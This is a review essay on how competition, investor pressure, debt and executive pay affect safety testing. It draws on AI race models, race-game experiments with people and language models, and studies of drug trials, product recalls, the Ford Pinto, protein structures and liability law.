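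Gan's paper gives too little attention to its discount rate of 3% a year, which is very low for a company funded by venture capital. At 25% a year, impatience and the externality together would come to about 6.3% a month, so competition would need to account for only about 2 percentage points of the 8.3%. Investor impatience could then be the main cause of the same hurried race, and the model can't determine whether it is.

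Restraint by one developer achieves fairly little. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share alone, the others slow down only from 50% to 35% and still create most of the danger. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. The restrained developer would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise is unlikely to last.

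Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, such audits do not slow the race because the reward for arriving first stays the same. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%.

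This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that an audit never delays a release. An evaluator who could block a launch until the company fixed a flaw would limit speed, but the model includes no such evaluator. The result is therefore weak evidence against testing requirements that can delay a release.

Gan's most unexpected result is that developers would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, publications are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

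### More rivals and more money

In Gan's main version, the risk of catastrophe rises sharply with the number of developers. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would go as fast as the model allows and face an 81% chance. Each additional developer increases competition and reduces the share of the danger that any one developer takes into account. If each additional developer instead adds its own danger to the total, the share of computing power put into research can fall as the field grows, and the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

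Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

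Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. A big funding round could therefore help or harm safety, depending on the market in which the company competes, because the money could pay for more care or more speed. They also find that mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to bind themselves can all help in some settings.

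### When competition improves safety

In all these models, precautions take time and no customer pays extra for them. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, by contrast, one AI provider serves several competing firms, which lose money from accidents and can give the AI model additional safety training themselves. Competition then leads them to do more of this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The firm gains mostly at its rivals' expense, so the industry as a whole gains much less.

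Suppose that five firms sell moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm gives its model about 53% more safety training than it would if the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profit. However, competition also lowers each firm's profit, so it has less to protect. With five firms instead of two, each gives its model about 17% less safety training. Both figures apply when firms add to the safety training that the provider has already done.

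The provider has more incentive to do safety training when it serves more firms, because one round of training benefits them all. It may still do too little, because the firms keep part of the savings.

The models give different results because they describe different kinds of harm. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, which customers notice and which cost firms money, while the race models cover a catastrophe that would harm everyone and that no customer pays to avoid.

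Competition for business customers might lead a developer to spend months testing whether its coding assistant makes mistakes, but only a week testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. The total hours of testing would not show this difference. Tsoy's model has only one provider, so it does not directly represent competition between frontier developers.

### People playing the race

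The experiments use a game based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where each team decides at every step whether to follow safety procedures. Skipping them is cheaper and faster, and the risk falls only on the team that skips them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a two-player online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and included 338 of them in the main analysis.

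Each of the two players ran a company. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

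Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured with a set of gambles, to predict their choices in the game. The data supported neither prediction, as players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices among the gambles did not predict their choices in the game.

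The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for players' backgrounds and for their playing in pairs. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The rules rewarded some unsafe play at every risk level, so the results don't show that people ignore risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also stays safe shares the prize and earns 59 units. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and, even when the maximum risk is 90%, adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so expected earnings rise to about 99 units. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, also playing Unsafe every round has slightly higher expected earnings than staying safe, even at the highest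 risk level.

In analyses they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, and that players who opened with an unsafe move were more likely to make others later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without an adjustment for the player's opening move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers say that all of these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

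### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People averaged 56%, and they differed from one another far more than copies of the same model usually did.

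These rates may be a poor measure of how the models weigh safety. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with two letters, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for "safe". Qwen was not one of the seven players, which may have understood the game better.

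Describing the company's executive in the prompt as keen on risk instead of averse to it also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, two models showed no steady rise in unsafe play as the number of rivals grew, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

### From small stakes to companies

A game like this can show that an incentive alone is enough to produce a behaviour. Players with no shareholders and no shortage of cash still tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. This makes it more believable that developers would match a rival's shortened tests, though the game cannot measure to what extent. The players received £2 for taking part and at most £5 more, and each decided alone in under two minutes. A company has lawyers, a board and a reputation, which might make it more careful.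 It also has billions of dollars at stake, which might make it more or less careful.

The experiment has two limitations that matter a great deal for AI. Every player had a rival, so it cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. People who could harm bystanders might take fewer risks out of conscience, or more because others would bear the harm.

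No player had an investor, either. Researchers could easily add one by having a third person fund each company and decide every few rounds whether to continue. They could pay some investors only if their company won and others whenever it finished without a setback, to test whether these terms changed how often the players chose Unsafe.

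## Studies of financial pressure and product safety in other industries

In the race experiments, players had only a few pounds at stake. Drug companies and manufacturers make hurried decisions with far more to lose, many of which leave records such as trial results and product recalls. Researchers have used these records to study whether cash, debt, executive pay or rivalry is linked to weaker testing or more dangerous products. Their main difficulty is that companies do not take on debt or face rivals at random. A badly run company may both borrow too much and make faulty products, and a simple comparison would then make debt look like the cause of the faults.

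### Young drug companies with one drug

A new drug normally goes through three rounds of human trials. Phase I is small and mostly checks safety, Phase II also checks whether the drug works, and Phase III can involve thousands of patients. After each round, the company decides whether the results justify paying for the next.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies put into trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, defined as those with at most $30 million in annual revenue. A typical early-stage company had no products on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

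They expected managers with a single drug to be reluctant to give it up. In their model, a company should go on to Phase II only if

$$pX - I \ge A,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the trial succeeds, $X$ the payoff if it does, $I$ the cost of the trial and $A$ what the drug is worth if the company drops it. The managers of a young company also gain a private benefit $b$ from continuing, so they go ahead whenever $pX - I + b \ge A$. This benefit might be their jobs, or expertise that is useful only for this drug. It can also stand for plain over-optimism. Senior managers at a large company choose among many drugs and have less reason to favour any one of them.

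Spare cash makes it easier for a company to fund a trial that costs more than its expected payoff, because the company needs to raise less from investors. For example, a Phase II trial might cost $24 million and have an expected payoff of only $15 million. A company with $5 million in the bank must raise $19 million from investors who can expect at most $15 million back, so the trial doesn't happen. A company with $10 million needs only $14 million more, so it can go ahead with the same poor drug.

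The data fit this account.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, cash below $30 million | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved to Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II, relative to mature companies | – | 4.7 points lower | 9.3 points lower |
| Those Phase II drugs that reached Phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |

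Most of the contrast comes from the cash-rich group. The differences between early-stage companies with little cash and mature companies could be due to chance. Of the drugs that moved quickly to Phase II, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved 29% of those from mature companies and 8.5% of those from early-stage ones.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the young companies were trying bolder drugs with bigger payoffs, which might have justified accepting worse odds. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs, and the seven that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million.

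Two other doubts are harder to remove. A company may hold a lot of cash because investors were excited about its drug, and its managers may have shared their excitement. The last row of the table rests on very few drugs, since only eight from early-stage companies reached Phase III in time. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which compares biotech companies with established drug firms across more than 3,000 projects, treats selection as the central problem in this kind of research. Firms choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so the drugs in trials are not comparable samples of what each type of firm can produce.

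Still, the result helps correct the simple testing-time model, in which large reserves encourage testing because the company can afford to wait. Here, cash removed the fear of collapse, but it also removed the need for money from investors who might have refused to provide it.

These companies did not skip any tests, however. Moving to Phase II means more testing, and the managers seem to have treated a doubtful result as a reason to continue. The nearest equivalent in AI is deciding whether test results are good enough for a launch, rather than how many weeks to spend on tests.

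Having more money can lead a company to take more risks without becoming careless. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou show in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* that when a drug company's net worth rises unexpectedly, it develops more novel drugs. These drugs are less likely to win approval but are based on more valuable patents. Krieger and colleagues see the shift toward novel drugs as an improvement because they think drug companies are normally too cautious about new ideas. The risk they describe is mainly that a project will fail and the company will lose money, rather than that the public will be harmed.

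Direct studies of venture funding and product safety are hard to find. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs that belonged to private companies, many of them probably venture-backed, and they thought venture funding could make a company either more or less likely to advance a weak drug. A venture fund that invests in stages can stop supporting a drug that looks poor. But it may also want the company to reach a later trial, because that makes it easier to list on the stock market. This pressure is strongest for young funds, which need early successes to show their own investors.

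### Debt and recalls

In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher likelihood of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product. Their recalls were also more frequent and more severe.

Kini and colleagues tried to separate the effects of debt from those of bad management by studying two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries for reasons outside any one company's control. They also studied companies that had a lot of debt falling due just as the financial crisis began. A manager who borrowed years earlier could hardly have planned for that timing, so these tests are much more convincing than simply comparing high-debt and low-debt firms. They are still not conclusive, because companies that borrow heavily may differ in other ways that matter most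 in a bad year.

Debt could lead to defects even if a company doesn't reduce its testing. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* (Shah, Ball and Netessine) identifies three drivers of later manufacturing recalls: the number of factory-installed options, the number of models on each assembly line, and how much of a plant's capacity is in use. A company that needs cash has an obvious reason to run its plants closer to capacity. Recalls therefore show that something went wrong before the product reached customers, but not that the company tested too little.

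### Listed companies

Most AI medical devices reach the US market by a route that does not require a prospective trial in people, so their makers have a lot of freedom over how much clinical testing to do. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI medical devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices.

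Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjusting for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with those that had some. Among the recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no reported clinical testing, compared with 78% for established listed companies and 97% for smaller listed ones.

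Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' pressure for faster launches may explain the difference, but they did not measure this pressure. Sales volume or device type could also explain it, since the study adjusted for neither. Listed companies probably sell more units of each device, which gives a flaw more chances to appear.

That last omission could matter a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 12% of those that combined software with hardware and 2% of software-only devices. If listed companies make more of the combined devices, part of those companies' higher recall rate is unrelated to investors. Ren and colleagues did not compare types of owner, so the size of that part is still unknown.

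In their study, the link between clinical testing and recalls is also weaker than the raw recall rates suggest. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. But for a typical device with no reported safety problems, the fuller model estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates almost entirely overlap.

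By contrast, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* that listed firms had fewer workplace injuries than comparable private ones, and linked the difference to closer attention from the media and regulators. The same attention could lead to more recalls at listed companies, if journalists and officials are more likely to notice their faulty products.

*Do IPO Firms Become Myopic?* used US census data covering nearly six million firm-years to match firms that went public with similar firms that stayed private. The newly listed firms grew faster for five years, and the matched data showed no evidence that they had become short-sighted. This weakens the assumption that listing a company on the stock market makes its managers focus more on the short term. However, growth does not measure safety, and a company can invest for the long term and still rush a launch.

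### Stock options and sudden setbacks

Boards often pay chief executives in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The executive gains if the share price rises, but the options are worth nothing if it falls. Boards use options to encourage bold projects.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, compared chief executives' stock option pay with later product recalls. According to a newspaper report reproduced by Public Citizen, a consumer group, they studied companies in two industries under close FDA regulation and averaged each chief executive's option pay over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. According to a press summary quoted in the blog post *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay raises the probability of a later recall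 by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would go to 13.5%, a modest rise for such a large change in pay.

The comparison can't easily separate the effect of stock options from the reasons for granting them. A board that wants more risk may grant more options, hire a daring chief executive and approve risky products.

Wowak and colleagues also found a weaker link at companies run by their founders or by long-serving chief executives. Perhaps these executives already have so much wealth and reputation tied to the company that the form of a single year's pay makes little difference. Founders still run several of the best-known AI developers, so changing how boards pay them may have less effect than the main result suggests.

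Deadlines that companies set for themselves can also lead to poor decisions. In *Rushed Innovation* (2021), Manuel Hermosilla found that large drug companies licensed more drugs from other developers in the year after a product they had counted on failed in Phase III. Licensing normally takes longer because it requires extensive planning and careful negotiation. In *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), published by ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, Hermosilla reports that drugs licensed in this rush were about 10% less likely to reach the market than those licensed in normal conditions.

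Because a company can't choose when a late-stage trial will fail, this is a better test of the effects of hurry than most. Even so, the drugs available at short notice may have been ones that other buyers had passed over. Hermosilla considers weaker checks before purchase a possible cause, but sees more evidence that hasty contracts left matters unsettled and led to friction between the two companies. Hurry may therefore have damaged the working relationship more than it weakened the vetting of the drug.

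### Scientists racing to publish

The best evidence on rivalry comes from structural biologists, who have no shareholders. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) used the database in *Race to the Bottom* because it scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality.

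Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using facts that scientists knew before they began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to have rival teams working on them at once (about 10%, compared with 6%). Scientists finished them roughly two and a half months sooner, when a structure typically took 1.8 years, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores were normally distributed, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

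Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap exists because important proteins are harder to work out. Adjusting for the size of the structure reduced the gap by only 10%. The gap was also similar when they compared promising and unpromising projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing the exciting topics cannot explain it.

The study's most persuasive check uses publicly funded groups assigned to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. Quality fell as a structure's promise rose, but it fell less for these groups than for other scientists. If difficulty were the cause, the drop should have been similar for both.

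Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed their project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. This bears closely on whether rivals cause people to test less, although survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour in a laboratory.

Time alone is a poor measure of how careful scientists were. The publicly funded groups took an average of 0.6 years from collecting their data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists, yet the publicly funded groups' structures were slightly better on average. These groups worked on simpler proteins. Other scientists also often wait to deposit a structure until the paper is ready, so their 1.7 years include writing as well as checking.

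The harm from this race was mostly repairable. Later teams redid many of the poor protein structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Rival drug makers and the recalls they choose to make

Competition among drug manufacturers shows a more worrying pattern. When a patent ends, other companies can sell copies without repeating the original trials if they show that the copies are equivalent. They can't change what is in the drug, but they have some freedom in how they make it. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each company faced. The data covered 939 recalls at 64 companies between 2002 and 2014, according to *Extreme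 price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

Serious recalls, which managers have little choice about, were more common where competition was greater. Recalls for minor problems such as small labelling mistakes, where managers have much more choice, were less common. If competition only made companies careless, both kinds should have increased. Ball and colleagues' explanation is that competition lowers manufacturing standards and tempts managers to overlook problems they can get away with ignoring.

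The drug recall data show an association, and drugs that attract many competitors may differ in age, price or difficulty of manufacture. Difficulty of manufacture alone does not easily explain the split between serious and minor recalls, since a drug that is hard to make should have more of both. Earlier economic research finds that competition tends to improve quality when regulators fix the price, because companies have little else to compete on, but studies disagree about what happens when companies set their own prices.

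### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Of these findings, the effect of rivalry applies best to AI. The structural biologists had no investors and no debt, and anyone could look up the quality of their work, yet they still rushed the projects that mattered most. AI developers also compete to be first, and outsiders can see much less of how well they test their models. If the pattern holds, developers will rush their most important models more than their minor ones, even though safety requires taking more care with the important ones.

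Managers at AI companies also have freedom in how they interpret evidence, and this may matter more in AI than in medicine. A regulator can refuse to approve an overoptimistic company's drug, so many of the company's mistakes end as failed trials. An AI developer that interprets its test results too generously often faces no comparable barrier before the public starts using the model. It also has more freedom than a drug maker to decide what counts as a problem. If AI companies report fewer minor problems, their models could therefore be safer, or the companies could be reporting a smaller share of the problems they find. The drug recalls are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

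Attachment to a single product applies more to companies that sell little except AI models than to Alphabet or Microsoft. It is probably weaker in AI than in drug development, because a developer can replace a disappointing model within months. But the cancer trials give reason to doubt that a company with billions in cash will take its time.

An AI developer could plausibly face a setback like those of the drug companies in Hermosilla's study if its big new model disappoints and its managers need something else to launch. The comparison is loose, since those companies were buying products rather than testing their own.

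The findings on debt apply less well to the leading AI companies, as long as they have plenty of cash, but could matter for smaller startups or developers that borrow heavily to pay for computers. The evidence on stock options and stock-market listing is too mixed, and varies too much by type of company, to support a firm prediction.

None of the effect sizes can be applied to AI. A recall has a date, a product and an official record, while an AI company can change a model on its own servers without announcing that anything was wrong. Even for AI medical devices, Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. Researchers would also struggle to repeat Hill and Stein's best comparison, which needs a group that does the same work without caring who finishes first. No such group builds frontier AI models.

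## Recalls, liability and required testing for drugs and cars

In the simple testing-time model, a company tests for longer if it would lose more from a missed flaw. Drug and car recalls give some idea of how large that private loss is and whether the prospect of it makes companies careful. Governments have not relied on that prospect alone to keep drugs and cars safe. In the United States, a drug company must convince a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A carmaker can sell a new model without the safety regulator's approval, but must recall it if a safety defect emerges.

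### How investors react to a recall

A company that recalls a product pays to repair, replace or destroy it. It may also lose sales, and injured customers may sue. Investors who expect these costs to reduce future profits pay less for the shares, so economists use the fall in the share price to estimate the total cost. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the recall and treat the difference from its actual movement as the effect of the recall.

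This estimate is too low if investors half expected the recall. Suppose a company is worth $V$ without a recall and $V-K$ with one, and investors put the chance of a recall at $p$. The company is then already valued at $V-pK$, and the announcement lowers that value by only

$$(V-pK)-(V-K)=(1-p)K.$$

The best-known study is Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). An earlier version, printed in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), covered 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982. Over the two weeks around the recall news, the companies' shares fell an average of 6.1% relative to the market. Direct costs, such as destroying the recalled drugs, came to about 0.5% of the companies' value, so shareholders lost roughly twelve times as much as the recall itself cost. When someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, Johnson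 & Johnson spent about $100 million on the recall, new packaging and advertising, and its market value fell by more than $1 billion.

Jarrell and Peltzman could not explain most of this gap. To check whether lawsuits could account for it, they looked at the drug company A. H. Robins, which in 1974 withdrew a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield after some users died. Its shares lost about $150 million in value. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that the withdrawal and all the litigation would cost about $43 million in 1974 money, which suggested that investors had greatly overreacted, but investors had actually underestimated the losses. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985 because of Dalkon Shield claims, and more than $2 billion eventually went into a trust for the victims.

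Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large car recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.6%, a loss in value of about $200 per recalled car, although General Motors spent only about $35 per recalled car in 1982. The loss was not clearly related to the number of cars recalled, which is surprising if investors were reacting to the cost of the recall.

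Shares of rival drug makers and carmakers fell too, by about 1% in both industries. Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, said that other drug makers together lost more money than the recalling company. One recall seems unlikely to reduce demand for a whole industry's drugs, and Butters thought investors might be overreacting. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, also found losses for the recalling companies, but brief gains for their rivals.

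The car results did not hold up well. Carmakers recalled vehicles so often that one recall could distort the measured effect of the next. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) reexamined the results, correcting the data and keeping only recalls that did not overlap with others. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, reports their result and adds a larger sample of recalls, each involving more than 250,000 vehicles.

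| Study | Car recalls | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.5% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, from the same period | −0.3%, could be chance |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.3%, could be chance |

Stephan's margin of error implies a true average between a loss of about 0.4% and a gain of about 1%. That range is hard to reconcile with a typical loss of 2.5%, but it includes the 0.22% loss that Astvansh and Eshghi (2022) estimate, which is about $81 million per recall. Investors therefore probably do punish car recalls, but only slightly.

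The penalty may be larger for drugs because a drug maker usually has to destroy the recalled product, while a carmaker can replace a part. *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) found that, in recalls outside the car industry, shares fell further when companies replaced products or refunded customers than when they repaired the products.

### Whether managers notice the penalty

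A fall in the share price can deter managers only if they know about it. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) studied 91 large car recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in advance. Shares fell by 0.64% over two days, then gained 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days after the news. The losses were statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the rules vigorously and Chrysler was close to bankruptcy.

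An engineer or product manager sees only a few recalls in a career. In about 40% of the individual cases, the shares rose. On 64% of the announcement days, the *Journal* also carried other news about the same company, so a manager who saw the shares fall could easily blame something else. Chief executives who hold a lot of shares presumably watch more closely, but they don't choose every component.

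### Why Ford kept selling the Pinto

The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Ford rushed it to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978, almost eight years after the Pinto went on sale. By then the regulator had counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. In 1981, a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against Ford, citing evidence that the company's own crash tests had exposed the fuel tank's weakness before launch.

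Bromiley and Marcus use the case to ask when selling a defective car pays. If a company cares only about expected income, its gain is

$$G = I - P \times C,$$

where $I$ is the extra income from selling the defective car instead of a sound one, $P$ the chance of a recall and $C$ the cost of that recall.

| Millions of 1981 dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the tank | 16.5 | 34.5 |
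| Profit from launching earlier | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Cost of lawsuits | −23.6 | −33.6 |
| Gain if there is no recall | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| Cost of a recall | 33.8 | 150.8 |

On these figures, Ford would have saved money by not fixing the tank, even after paying the victims, so lawsuits alone gave it too little reason to fix it. The threat of a recall would have made the fix the cheaper choice if managers thought the chance of a recall was more than about 16% using the low estimates, or 14% using the high ones.

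However, the estimated profit from launching earlier looks ten times too small. The low estimate assumes that a five-month delay would have cost Ford 95,000 sales at $6,500 each. Bromiley and Marcus value those sales at $62.8 million, but they come to about $618 million. With the same profit margin, launching five months earlier was worth about $122 million. The high estimate, which assumes an eight-month delay, rises to about $198 million. Ford's gain without a recall would then be between $115 million and $199 million. Even if a recall had been certain, the fix would have been worthwhile only if the gain was near the bottom of its range and the recall cost near the top.

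The corrected figures overstate what Ford would have lost by delaying, because they count every delayed sale as lost, when many buyers would have waited or bought another Ford. Even so, Ford seems to have had much more to gain from launching early than from saving the $11 to $23 per car that a safer tank would have cost. A company in that position has little reason to act on a bad test result if fixing the problem takes months.

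### Waiting for someone else to go first

Penalties for recalls can also encourage companies to keep quiet. *Hiding in the Herd* found that car recalls come in clusters, in which one company's recall sets off others. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *Study*, the research covered 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013, and 73% fell into clusters that lasted 34 days on average. The first company in a cluster suffered a 67% larger share-price penalty than those that followed. According to Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, the researchers think this leads to unnecessary delays, whether or not carmakers time their recalls consciously.

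The first recall in a cluster may also involve a more serious or surprising defect, which would explain part of its larger penalty. Still, a manager who knows about a defect has a financial reason to wait for a rival to announce a recall first, and customers keep driving the defective car in the meantime.

Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* estimates from share-price reactions that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, and that this is far too little to make firms take the right amount of care. Jovanovic proposes taxing each recall and paying firms a steady subsidy. In the model, a defect leads to a recall, but in practice a company that can hide a defect for a few months would have even more reason to do so if recalls were taxed.

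### What lawsuits change

Individual lawsuits seem to worry investors even less than recalls do. *Using the Event Study Methodology to Measure the Social Costs* examined 144 new product liability suits against six carmakers between 1985 and 2000, and 465 later events in such cases. Share prices generally did not react, except to the most extreme and unusual events. But one ordinary claim is trivial for a large carmaker, and investors may already have allowed for a steady stream of them.

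Litigation has a clearer effect on the products that companies launch. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) covers 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors that weren't being sued also introduced fewer new devices of that type. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies kept filing patents at the same rate, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than the earlier ones.

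Lawsuits over a dangerous device can delay its safer replacement, even though the threat of being sued may encourage careful testing before launch. Once patients start suing, the company's lawyers may advise against a quick redesign, because the plaintiffs can present the change as evidence that the original was defective. Lawsuits also take up money and managers' time.

Galasso and Luo also found that the likelihood of lawsuits depended substantially on whether reports of harm were public. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected such reports for about 100 types of device in a database that it never published. Regulation can also displace liability. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval takes precedence over state liability law for devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices then fell.

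Lawsuits do the most damage to innovation when they fall on a company that gains little from the product. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a material. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that the higher liability risk for such suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting. Large suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers because the possible claims were far larger than the profits.

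This is the problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, except that here the injured people sue the firm's supplier. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model could go bankrupt in the same way, leaving patients to sue the model's developer. The developer might respond by testing medical uses more thoroughly, or it might simply forbid them.

Other studies that Galasso and Luo review found that more liability can increase innovation. When some American states reduced doctors' liability, patents for medical devices fell there, probably because doctors had less reason to pay for safer equipment. One theoretical model they cite, by Chen and Hua (2012), implies that more liability can sometimes reduce testing. In the model, a company can invest in safety before the sale or fix problems afterwards. More liability encourages both, but each reduces the need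 for the other. Raising liability from a low level at first reduces investment before the sale, and only higher levels increase it.

### Drugs need approval before sale

Courts act after the harm and can misjudge its cost. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, describe rules that apply before sale and recalls that follow it as ways to strengthen the incentives that liability provides. Drug regulation relies mostly on rules before sale. The three phases of human trials follow laboratory and animal studies and lead to a review by the FDA, which describes the typical course like this:

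| Stage | People taking part | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years |
| FDA review | – | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs |

A Phase III trial commonly costs tens of millions of dollars, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The company pays for the trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough.

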